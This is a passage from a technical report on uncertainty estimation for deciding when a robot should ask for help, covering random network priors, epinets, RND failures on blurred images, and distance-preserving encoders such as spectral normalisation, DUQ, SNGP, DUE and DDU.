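A random prior can read the raw input, the encoder's features, or both. If it reads only the features, it can't distinguish inputs that the encoder has collapsed together. Connecting it directly to the camera image and joint positions, as the 2018 methods did, avoids this problem because no trained network has discarded information first. But a random network responds much more strongly to some input changes than to others, and its weights don't depend on which changes matter.

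### How a random network responds to raw input

The simplest random prior is linear, $p(x)=w^\top x$, with $d$ inputs and independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance $1/d$. When the input changes from $x_i$ to $x^*$, the mean squared change in the output, over all draws of the weights, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x^*)-p(x_i))^2\big]=\frac{1}{d}\,\|x^*-x_i\|^2 .$$

On average, then, the prior's response depends only on the straight-line distance between two images. Suppose the table-clearing robot's image has 100,000 pixel values, each in units of its own standard deviation. Tea in the mug changes 200 of them by two units each, and a red tablecloth changes 60,000 by the same amount. The mean squared response is 0.008 for the tea and 2.4 for the tablecloth, which is 300 times as large. A deep random network doesn't follow this formula exactly, but nothing in its design favours the tea.

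A single draw of the weights can also, by chance, be almost insensitive to one particular change. With one output, the squared response falls below 1% of its mean in about 8% of draws, but the average over ten independent outputs falls that low in fewer than one draw in a hundred million. Extra outputs or ensemble members protect against an unlucky draw, but they don't change the ratio of 300.

### Normalising the input

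The formula assumes that all inputs are on comparable scales. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and joint angles are in radians, a pixel that changes by 100 contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared response as a joint that moves by one radian. The output of a prior that reads these raw numbers would hardly change if an arm were in the wrong position.

A frozen network can't adjust to such differences, so Burda and colleagues standardise and clip every input $x_j$ of their random target:

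$$\tilde x_j=\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{x_j-m_j}{s_j},\,-5,\,5\Big),$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the running mean and standard deviation of that input. To get starting values, they let an agent act at random for a small number of steps before training begins. The target and the predictor both receive the normalised input, while the policy network does not.

Their recipe was designed for an exploring agent, and it needs some care when used to decide when a robot should ask for help. A pixel that never changed during the demonstrations has a standard deviation near zero, so even a faint shadow there reaches the limit of 5. Clipping also makes a sensor reading six standard deviations from normal look the same as one sixty away. And if the running averages continue to update while the robot works, the red tablecloth gradually stops registering as unusual, although nobody has shown the robot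 what to do with it. Freezing $m_j$ and $s_j$ at the end of training prevents this.

The scale of the prior's output can also be normalized. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) used random priors to guide exploration in a suite of small test environments. It ran a random policy for 100 steps in each environment and rescaled the priors' outputs to mean zero and variance one, so one scale setting could serve environments with very different rewards. Even so, the agent built on the epinet (the small add-on network) was less robust to changes in the problem's scale than the other agents.

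### Random network distillation on blurred images

Even with normalised inputs, RND can give an unfamiliar image a lower score than a familiar one. Choi and Chung (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*, trained RND on CIFAR-10 images and then blurred the test images. They used the singular value decomposition to write each colour channel as a weighted sum of simple patterns, then dropped the 28 patterns with the smallest weights. This leaves at most four patterns per channel in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. RND gave the blurred images a lower error than the originals throughout training.

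A linear calculation suggests a reason. When gradient descent fits a linear predictor to a linear target, the remaining error along each direction of the input shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda_j$ per step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training images along that direction. Broad shading varies a lot between photographs and fine texture varies little. If their variances are 100 and 1 and $\eta=0.005$, then after 100 steps the error in the shading has practically vanished, while 61% of the error in the texture remains. The predictor therefore still makes an error when it copies a sharp image, and a smaller one when it copies a blurred image, because blurring removes texture. Deep networks may behave differently, so this is only a plausible account of the experiment.

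The same weakness appeared with real datasets. The table gives the AUROC, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar pictures usually scored as *less* novel than familiar ones. TinyImageNet contains everyday objects and animals, LSUN contains rooms and outdoor scenes, and CelebA contains faces.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary RND | RND trained with blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
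| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| CelebA | House numbers | 0.410 | 0.999 |

To get the last column, Choi and Chung used a second random target $g_1$ alongside the usual target $g_0$. The predictor learned to copy $g_0$ on the original pictures $D$ and $g_1$ on their blurred versions $D_1$:

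$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{x\in D}\|\hat g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\|^2+\sum_{x\in D_1}\|\hat g_\theta(x)-g_1(x)\|^2 .$$

The score of a new picture is still the distance between the predictor's output and that of $g_0$. Blurred pictures now get a high score because the predictor's output on them differs from that of $g_0$. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 pictures, ordinary RND flagged 0.8% of the house numbers and the new version flagged 96.9%.

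The improvement depends on choosing a suitable distortion. When they reduced the contrast instead of blurring, detection of house numbers rose from 0.8% to 46.8%, but detection of LSUN scenes fell from 76.2% to almost zero. They also tuned the amount of blur on validation images from outside the training distribution, which a robot's designer may not have. A rule that needs no such images, and spaces several levels of blur evenly, did nearly as well as the tuned blur. With four levels, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.964 and 0.988 for the three unfamiliar datasets they tried.

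Their tests suggest that the predictor's internal activations also lose information about the pictures during ordinary RND training. They trained a seven-layer classifier on the output of the predictor's 27th layer. It recognised 66.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures when the predictor still had its random starting weights, 57.2% after ordinary RND training, and 70.3% after training with blurred pictures.

Blur is a realistic danger for the table-clearing robot. Steam from the tea could fog the lens, and the novelty score might fall just when the robot most needs to stop.

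### The epinet

A prior on learned features avoids some of these problems. The inputs are a few hundred numbers instead of a hundred thousand, and training has already weighted them by their use for the task. The epinet in *Epistemic Neural Networks* adds such a prior to an existing base network with weights $\zeta$. It reads that network's features $\phi_\zeta(x)$ together with a random vector $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The combined prediction is

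$$f_\theta(x,z)=\underbrace{\mu_\zeta(x)}_{\text{base network}}+\underbrace{\sigma^L_\eta\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{trainable}}+\underbrace{\sigma^P\big(\mathrm{sg}[\phi_\zeta(x)],z\big)}_{\text{fixed random prior}} .$$

The vector $z$ plays the role of the member number $k$ in an ensemble. Each value of $z$ gives one prediction, and the spread of the predictions over many values of $z$ measures epistemic uncertainty. The trainable part, $\sigma^L_\eta$, starts with outputs near zero. Each training step draws a few values of $z$ and adjusts $\sigma^L_\eta$ so that the sum fits the labels for all of them. On ImageNet, a thousand draws of $z$ took less than half the total computation.

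The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop gradient". Training treats the features as constants, so no gradient passes through the epinet into the encoder. Osband and colleagues found that stopping the gradient more reliably produced models that did well on new data. But it also means that training the epinet can't make the encoder keep information about the inside of a mug, even if that information would improve the uncertainty estimate.

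A stop gradient does not freeze the encoder. If the base network keeps learning from its own predictions, $\phi_\zeta(x)$ changes, and so does the prior's value at a given image, even though the prior's weights stay the same. On ImageNet, the base network was fully trained and frozen before the epinet was added. A designer who later retrains the robot's encoder has to retrain the epinet and set the help threshold again.

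In the linear case, the epinet's predictions provably approach the exact Bayesian posterior as the dimension of $z$ grows. But the proof assumes that the epinet reads the raw input $x$, so the result doesn't cover an epinet that reads features that have lost information about $x$.

The experiments don't test for collapse either. They score *joint* predictions, the probabilities a model gives to several labels at once. Suppose a drawing looks half like a rabbit and half like a duck. If people disagree about it, two people's labels may differ. If the network hasn't learned what the drawing shows, the two labels should be the same, whether rabbit or duck. Joint predictions distinguish these cases. On ImageNet, the epinet's joint predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. However, the test images came from the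 same source as the training images, so a good score doesn't require the model to recognise a new kind of image.

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published trial of a prior that reads only learned features. The team used an epinet to choose which new videos to recommend on Facebook Reels. One trained network turned each user's data into vectors of 128 numbers, another did the same for each video, and the epinet and its prior read both sets of vectors through a stop gradient. In a five-day test with about 12 million users in each group, the new method increased views of new videos by 17% overall. Likes per view also rose, most for videos that few people had seen. The comparison group had neither the epinet nor the extra network it was attached to, so the test doesn't show how much the random prior contributed.

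A missed novelty is also cheap in that setting, since the system merely fails to try out a good video.

### Which features to use on a robot

Römer and colleagues give two reasons for running RND on a robot policy's features. The first, that it needs less data, has solid support. They trained on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and only 10 for each task on a real robot, far too few to learn from scratch what ordinary camera images look like. The second is that unusual features indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do. They support this only with argument, since none of the methods they compared applied RND to raw images.

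Without the second score, RND on these features reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.67 over five tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was highest for pushing a chair (0.80) and lowest for pushing a T-shaped block (0.55). In the block task, its correct alarms came on average 2% of the way through the run. Such early alarms, combined with near-chance accuracy, suggest that RND flagged nearly every run at the start. Features can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed novelty.

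A policy computes many sets of features, so the designer has to choose which of them the random prior takes as input. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that generate movements by flow matching, which refines random noise into a movement over several steps. The last-layer features of such a policy depend on the noise and the step as well as the camera image, so the same image gives different features each time. This variation is unrelated to novelty and only interferes with a novelty score.

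They removed it by computing the features at the first step only, always from the same noise vector $a_0^*$:

$$\phi^*(x)=\phi(x,\;t=0,\;a_0^*).$$

They draw the noise vector at random once and keep it fixed. The first step is the right one to use because a noise vector is an ordinary input there for any image. At a later step, the fixed vector could be unusual for the image and wrongly raise the score.

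This had a large effect on RND. On π0.5, a policy with 3.6 billion parameters, they measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that catches every failure without false alarms. RND scored 0.49 with features from all steps and fresh noise, and 0.73 with the fixed noise. A second measure, which combines precision with the time of the alarm, improved from 0.51 to 0.35. Lower is better on this measure, and a missed failure counts as an alarm at the end.

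Replacing RND itself mattered much less. On the same fixed-noise features, the Mahalanobis distance, a simple statistical distance from the training data, scored 0.72, and a learned density model scored 0.76. For the smaller policy X-VLA, all three methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. RND on π0.5 ranged from 0.48 for a task with cups to 0.97 for stacking. For most tasks, the RND figures come from a single training run.

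Both versions of RND take the policy's last layer as input, so the comparison doesn't show whether an earlier layer or the image itself would have worked better. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector, which combines last-layer features with a check on whether successive plans agree, can miss failures in which the features and actions both look normal. They give the example of a robot that confidently ignores its instructions, and a robot that confidently lifts a full mug would be another.

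### Captions and pretrained encoders

The features needn't come from the robot's own policy. An encoder trained on a wide range of pictures and captions has probably met many cups of tea, and may keep a difference that a few hundred demonstrations with empty mugs gave the policy no reason to keep. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022) set up several such variants of RND to guide exploring agents:

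- *Visual RND.* The predictor reads the image and copies a random network.
- *Language RND.* The predictor reads a caption of the scene, supplied by the environment, and copies random features.
- *Network distillation.* The predictor reads the image and copies a pretrained encoder, for example from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.
- *Language distillation.* The predictor reads the image and learns to produce its caption. As a control, another version learned from captions shuffled among the images, to test whether the match between words and scene mattered.

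These variants would fail in different ways if used as a help trigger. A score computed only from captions is the same for any two scenes with the same caption. "A mug on a table" describes both the empty mug and the full one, and the proof of inherited collapse applies with the caption in place of the features. A more detailed caption might mention the tea, but it might equally mention the irrelevant red tablecloth.

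The proof does not apply to network distillation, because its predictor still reads the image. Suppose the pretrained encoder separates full mugs from empty ones, and the predictor was trained only on empty mugs. Given a full one, the predictor will probably output something close to the encoder's features for an empty mug, so the copying error rises. If the encoder instead gives both mugs the same features, the error rises only if the tea happens to change the predictor's output. With a pretrained target, unlike a random one, the designer cannot make sure that a small predictor is able to copy it. Some of the error on ordinary scenes may then come from a predictor that is too weak, not from a lack of data.

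### A prior on both the input and the features

The ImageNet version of the epinet combines the two kinds of prior. The first part of its prior is a random copy of the trainable network and reads the last-layer features and $z$. The second part is a set of 30 small random convolutional networks, one for each entry of $z$, which read the image directly. Each has three convolutional layers and a linear output layer. If $c_i(x)$ is the output of the $i$-th network, the second part contributes $\sum_i c_i(x)\,z_i$.

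In an ensemble, the same idea gives each member $k$ a prior $p_k$ on the features and an independent prior $r_k$ on the raw input:

$$q_k(x)=f_k(\phi(x))+\beta_\phi\,p_k(\phi(x))+\beta_x\,r_k(x).$$

Because the two priors are independent, their covariance is zero and their variances add. Before training, with the trainable part near zero,

$$\operatorname{Var}[q_k(x)]\approx\beta_\phi^2\operatorname{Var}[p_k(\phi(x))]+\beta_x^2\operatorname{Var}[r_k(x)].$$

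In the epinet this holds only on average, because both parts multiply the same $z$. If the first part's output is $m^\top z$ with $m$ constant, the variance over $z$ is $\|m+c\|^2=\|m\|^2+\|c\|^2+2\,m^\top c$. The last term averages to zero over random draws of the weights, but it is usually nonzero for a single draw. For two unrelated vectors of length 1 in 30 dimensions, this term typically raises or lowers the variance by about 0.4 from its average of 2.

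Training should then remove the spread on familiar inputs, and here the design has a weakness. The trainable part reads only features, while $r_k$ reads the whole image. Where several training images share the same features, $f_k$ can cancel only the average of $r_k$ over those images. With a squared-error loss and a linear $r_k$ like the one above, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{\beta_x^2}{d}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2,$$

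where $\bar x$ is the average of the training images with those features. More demonstrations give a better estimate of $\bar x$, but they don't make this term vanish, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. It is simply a measure of how unusual the pixels are for a scene with these features. A trainable part that also reads the raw input could cancel $r_k$ properly. Osband and colleagues gave the epinet both the input and the features in their small synthetic problems, where the input had at most 100 dimensions. With 100,000 pixel values, that would sacrifice much of the saving in computation and data that made features attractive.

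To see what the scale $\beta_x$ does, suppose the encoder has discarded both the tea and the tablecloth, so the feature part contributes a variance of 0.01 for either, as it does for an ordinary mug. A wine glass registers in the features and gets 0.5. The raw part adds $\beta_x^2$ times a factor of 0.008 for the tea and 2.4 for the tablecloth, as calculated earlier. The factor is 0.08 for the wine glass and 0.01 for an ordinary mug in slightly different light, which shifts every pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation.

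| Scene | $\beta_x=0$ | $\beta_x=1$ | $\beta_x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mug, slightly different light | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Mug of tea | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.138 |
| Red tablecloth | 0.01 | 2.41 | 38.41 |
| Wine glass | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.78 |

Suppose the robot asks for help when its uncertainty exceeds 0.1. Without a raw prior, it asks only about the wine glass and pours the tea without asking. As $\beta_x$ increases, the tablecloth triggers a request from about $\beta_x = 0.19$, the change of light from 3, and the tea only from about 3.4. By then the robot asks for help with every mug. The raw prior makes the tea detectable in principle, but it also causes so many false alarms that operators would switch the system off.

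Published tuning results give little guidance on this choice. *Epistemic Neural Networks* varied the scales of the two ImageNet priors separately. A scale of 1 worked well for both, and performance fell quickly when the scales were too large. On the synthetic problems, a scale that was too small also harmed joint predictions. All these tests measured predictions on data from the training distribution, so they don't show how much the image-reading part helps with unfamiliar scenes. To set $\beta_x$ for a help trigger, a designer needs some test scenes with harmless changes and others with changes that call for a different action.

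Restricting what the raw prior reads can help more than adjusting its scale. If it reads only the 2,000 pixel values around the gripper, the 200 that the tea changes make up a tenth of the input, and the tea's squared distance per pixel rises from 0.008 to 0.4. If the tablecloth shows in 500 of the 2,000, its squared distance per pixel is 1, which is 2.5 times the tea's instead of 300 times. With $\beta_x=0.5$, the tea scores 0.11 and the ordinary mug about 0.013, so the robot stops for the tea and carries on with ordinary mugs. However, it still stops for the tablecloth, and the raw prior no longer responds to anything outside the crop, such as a child's hand on the rack.

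## Constraining the encoder to preserve distances

A designer can also keep the random prior on the features and constrain the encoder during training so that it can't map different inputs to the same features.

The usual restriction is the bi-Lipschitz condition. Let $d(x,x')$ be a distance between two inputs. An encoder $\phi$ satisfies the condition if there are constants $0<L_1\le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

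$$L_1\,d(x,x')\;\le\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,d(x,x').$$

The lower bound prevents collapse because the left-hand side is positive whenever two inputs differ, so their features can't be equal. The upper bound keeps the map smooth. Without it, a slight change in the image could move the features far, and the network would generalise badly. Multiplying all features by ten multiplies both constants by ten, so the ranking of inputs depends on the ratio $L_2/L_1$.

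Some upper bound is easy to get. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite upper constant, although nobody knows its value after ordinary training. A positive lower constant is harder to get, because an encoder that squeezes 100,000 pixel values into a few hundred features can't have one for every conceivable image. Designers therefore hope for one on the images that a camera is likely to record.

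How well the condition works depends on the distance $d$. In the earlier pixel example, the mug of tea is at a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{200\cdot 2^2}\approx 28$ from the demonstration image, and the red tablecloth is at $\sqrt{60{,}000\cdot 2^2}\approx 490$. The encoder can place the tea further away than the tablecloth only if $28L_2>490L_1$, which requires a ratio $L_2/L_1$ above 17. An encoder with a smaller ratio preserves pixel distances more faithfully, but it must rank the two scenes in the wrong order.

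### The minimax argument for distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, argue that a classifier can't have the best worst-case uncertainty unless it can tell how far an input lies from its training data. They set the problem up as a game between the model, which has learned class probabilities $p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)$ for familiar inputs, and an adversary, who can choose any true probabilities for unfamiliar inputs and picks those that maximise the model's expected loss. The loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value.

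With $K$ classes, and $\pi(x)$ for the probability that $x$ belongs to the familiar domain, the model's best reply is

$$p(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,\frac1K .$$

The model should trust what it has learned on familiar inputs and spread its probability evenly on the others. The Brier score, a squared error on probabilities, shows why. Against a prediction $p$, nature does most damage by making the class with the smallest $p_j$ the true one, which costs the model

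$$\sum_k p_k^2+1-2\min_j p_j\;\ge\;\frac1K+1-\frac2K=1-\frac1K ,$$

with equality only for the uniform prediction. If a robot must choose between two grips on an unfamiliar object, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 risk a loss of 1.96, while equal probabilities never lose more than 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of scores that includes the logarithmic one.

The argument makes strong assumptions. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede in a footnote to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the uniform answer is conservative, because it assumes that unfamiliar data are adversarial and that all classes differ in meaning. Under these assumptions the tablecloth is as dangerous as the tea, since nature can make the robot's least likely movement the right one in either scene. The game also omits the option of asking for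 help.

The solution contains $\pi(x)$ but no distance. The proof takes $\pi(x)$ as given, and distance comes in afterwards as a way to estimate it. The theorem requires some measure of familiarity, and distance is one of several candidates.

The 2020 definition of distance awareness also has an odd consequence. It requires an uncertainty $u(x)=v\big(d(x,\mathcal X_{\text{in}})\big)$, where $v$ is monotonic and $d$ is the average squared distance from $x$ to the familiar inputs. For straight-line distance,

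$$\mathbb E_{x'}\|x-x'\|^2=\|x-\mu\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the familiar inputs. If the data form two clusters, the empty space midway between them then counts as the most familiar place of all. Distance to the nearest training input suits a help trigger better, and it is closer to how the methods below behave.

### DUQ and the two-sided gradient penalty

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a classifier that compares features with one stored centre, or centroid, per class. For class $c$ with centroid $e_c$ of $n$ entries and a trainable matrix $W_c$, the similarity is

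$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|W_c\,\phi(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $K_c$, and the prediction counts as uncertain if that value is small. Training pulls each input's features towards the centroid of its class and away from the other centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of the features in its class.

Nothing so far says where an unfamiliar input should go. To make the model sensitive to its input, DUQ adds a penalty at each training step:

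1. Compute every $K_c$ for a training input and add them up.
2. Differentiate the sum with respect to the input, which gives one number per pixel.
3. Add $\lambda\big[\,\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\|^2-1\,\big]^2$ to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total loss with respect to the weights and update them.

The two-sided penalty applies to gradients longer or shorter than 1. A one-sided version, $\lambda\max(0,\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\|^2-1)$, penalizes only gradients longer than 1, so an encoder that gives every input the same features incurs no penalty. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the one-sided penalty left regions far from the data where the model was wrongly certain, and the two-sided penalty removed them.

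Even the two-sided penalty doesn't imply the lower bound. For example, a model with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that outputs $x_1$ has gradient $(1,0)$ everywhere. The gradient's length is 1, so the penalty is zero, yet the output doesn't depend on $x_2$. The penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each training input, not in the directions at right angles to it. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more work on why the penalty helps. One possible reason is that $K_c$ has zero gradient when an input sits exactly on its centroid, so the penalty discourages the encoder from mapping a whole class to one point.

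Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because accuracy tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises. For photographs, the DUQ paper chose the value whose uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on familiar validation images. This requires no novel images. The software library *probly* (2026), which includes DUQ, uses $\lambda=0.5$.

The second differentiation slows training considerably. One pass through the training data took 21 seconds for an ordinary classifier, 27 for DUQ without the penalty and 103 with it. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ didn't reach reasonable quality on two larger image collections and attributes this to the penalty. DUQ did train after spectral normalisation replaced the penalty and the settings were chosen carefully. But Liu and colleagues trained DUQ to 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, one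 of those two collections.

### Spectral normalisation

A gradient penalty acts only at the inputs where it is computed, so it is never applied to images of tea, which appear in no demonstration. Spectral normalisation acts on the weights, so it affects every input. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilise image generators. The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Dividing $W$ by $\sigma(W)$ gives a layer that cannot increase the length of any vector.

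Computing all singular values at every step would be slow, so the method estimates the largest one by power iteration. Each matrix has a helper vector $u$, which starts out random. At every training step:

$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \hat\sigma=u^\top W v .$$

Multiplying $u$ alternately by $W$ and $W^\top$ turns it towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Suppose $W$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and $u$ starts midway between the axes. The estimate is 2.86 after one round and 2.998 after two. The weights change little between training steps, so Miyato and colleagues keep $u$ from one step to the next and find that one round per step is enough.

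For uncertainty estimation, Liu and colleagues use a softer rule with an adjustable cap $c$:

$$W\leftarrow\begin{cases}c\,W/\hat\sigma & \text{if }\hat\sigma>c,\\ W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This method adds little computation, which is also why *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) prefers it to gradient penalties.

Spectral normalisation provides only the upper bound, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances, so the layer can still shrink them. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.003 becomes one with 1 and 0.001, and a matrix of zeros passes unchanged, so a plain stack of such layers can still collapse its inputs.

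### How residual blocks provide the lower bound

The lower bound comes from residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. A residual block computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small trainable network. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\alpha<1$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le\|x-x'\|+\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le(1+\alpha)\|x-x'\| .$$

For the other side, write $x-x'$ as the difference between the two outputs minus the difference between the two values of $g$:

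$$\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|+\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|+\alpha\|x-x'\| .$$

Rearranging gives $\|h(x)-h(x')\|\ge(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\|$. The shortcut passes on the full difference between two inputs, and $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it. For $B$ blocks in a row the factors multiply:

$$(1-\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^B\,\|x-x'\| .$$

With ten blocks, the guarantee depends strongly on $\alpha$:

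| $\alpha$ | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 | $6\times10^{12}$ |

At $\alpha=0.9$ the lower bound still excludes exact collapse, but two images could end up ten billion times closer in feature space than they were as images, and rounding errors would erase a difference that small. At $\alpha=0.1$ the bound is useful, but the ratio of 7.4 is below the 17 needed to rank the tea above the tablecloth. With ten blocks, that ranking becomes possible at about $\alpha=0.14$.

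These are worst cases, because the factor reaches its minimum only if every block shrinks the same difference by as much as its cap allows. Shallow networks also have tighter guarantees. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies residual connections and spectral normalisation to networks about five layers deep, where $\alpha=0.5$ would keep the factor between 0.03 and 7.6.

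### How practical encoders loosen the constraint

The proof requires $\alpha$ below 1, but image encoders often exceed this in practice. Liu and colleagues found that a cap below 1 reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks, so they recommend the smallest cap that keeps the original accuracy, which was $c=6$ for their main image network. The lower bound no longer holds at that value. For example, a residual block with $g(x)=-x$ satisfies the cap because $g$ has Lipschitz constant 1, yet the block outputs zero for every input. Liu and colleagues report that the cap still improved their uncertainty estimates, and suggest that some other mechanism may be responsible.

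In their transformer language model, they normalised only one layer near the output, with $c=0.95$. They did not normalise the hidden layers because they judged that pretraining on masked words had already taught the model to preserve distances. Many robot policies are also transformers, and a designer who copies this method is relying on pretraining rather than on the proof to preserve distances.

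Miyato and colleagues flatten a convolution's weights into an ordinary matrix before measuring its norm, so the result differs from the convolution's true stretching factor. A later method by van Amersfoort and colleagues, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), uses exact power iteration for fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions. For larger convolutions, it uses an estimate that can be too low, so the true factor may exceed the cap.

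Batch normalisation can undo the cap altogether. This common layer standardises each channel $i$ of a network's activations with a variance $s_i^2$, then multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. Its Lipschitz constant is

$$\max_i\frac{|\gamma_i|}{s_i}.$$

Batch normalisation stretches differences tenfold in a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1. In image networks trained without spectral normalisation, van Amersfoort and colleagues found Lipschitz constants up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. If a convolution capped at 0.9 is followed by a batch normalisation layer with constant 12, $g$ can have a constant as high as 10.8. DUE therefore constrains batch normalisation layers too. It computes each layer's constant and, if the constant exceeds the cap, divides the scales $\gamma_i$ by it.

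The correction limits how much the whole network can stretch a difference, but it doesn't restore the lower bound, since DUE sets its cap at 3. The steps that reduce image resolution between blocks aren't bi-Lipschitz either, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call them the main limitation of their method.

Reversible networks avoid these problems by construction. A typical reversible layer splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

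$$a'=a+F(b),\qquad b'=b+G(a').$$

Anyone who knows $a'$ and $b'$ can recover $b=b'-G(a')$ and then $a=a'-F(b)$, whatever the networks $F$ and $G$ are, so no two inputs share an output. But the network can't reduce resolution anywhere, so the features must be as large as the image. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that such networks use a lot of memory and are difficult to train. Reversibility also doesn't ensure a useful lower constant. For example, multiplying every input by 0.0001 is reversible, but it shrinks the differences between inputs so much that a later layer can barely detect them.

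### Output stages of SNGP, DUE and DDU

An encoder that keeps inputs apart still needs an output stage to produce an uncertainty estimate. An ordinary classification layer bases its confidence on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, so an input far from the boundary gets high confidence even if nothing like it occurred in training. Each design therefore adds an output stage that responds to distance from the training features.

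| Design | Constraint on the encoder | Output stage | Signal of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Two-sided gradient penalty | One centroid per class | Low similarity to every centroid |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation, residual blocks | Gaussian process built from random cosines | Variance of the outputs |
| DUE | The same, including batch normalisation | Gaussian process built from inducing points | Variance, or entropy of the class probabilities |
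| DDU | Spectral normalisation, residual blocks | Ordinary classifier, plus a density fitted afterwards | Low density of the features |

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues, passes the features through a frozen random layer:

$$\Phi(x)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\!\big(-W\phi(x)+b\big),$$

where $D$ is typically 1,024 and nobody trains $W$ or $b$. A linear layer on top learns the prediction. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty is

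$$u(x)=\Phi(x)^\top\Big(I+\tfrac1{\sigma^2}\sum_i\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1}\Phi(x),$$

the linear posterior variance from the start of the report's account of random priors, with $\Phi(x)$ in place of the input. For classification, a weight that depends on the predicted probabilities replaces $1/\sigma^2$.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that this variance shrinks as the dataset grows, even where there are no data. Because there are only $D$ cosines, every input shares some of its cosine pattern with the training inputs. Suppose a distant input's $\Phi$ has length 1 and each training example adds just 0.0001 to the matrix above in that direction. The input's variance is then $1/(1+0.0001N)$, which is 0.91 for a thousand examples and 0.0099 for a million. In their one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high after a thousand examples,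 but after a million it was as low as among the data. A robot's dataset can reach that size quickly, because every frame of every demonstration is a training example.

DUE keeps the full Gaussian process, which corresponds to infinitely many cosines, and saves computation by summarising the training data with a few inducing points, artificial examples whose positions in feature space it learns. Ten inducing points were enough to classify images into ten classes. Far from these points, the variance returns to its prior value however large the dataset is. DUE also handles regression, which a policy that outputs continuous movements needs and which DUQ's class-by-class loss doesn't support.

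Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether such output stages are needed at all. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with a constrained encoder. It then makes one pass through the training data to compute the mean $m_c$ and covariance $S_c$ of the features in each class, and scores a new input by the density

$$q(\phi(x))=\sum_c q(c)\,\mathcal N\big(\phi(x);\,m_c,S_c\big),$$

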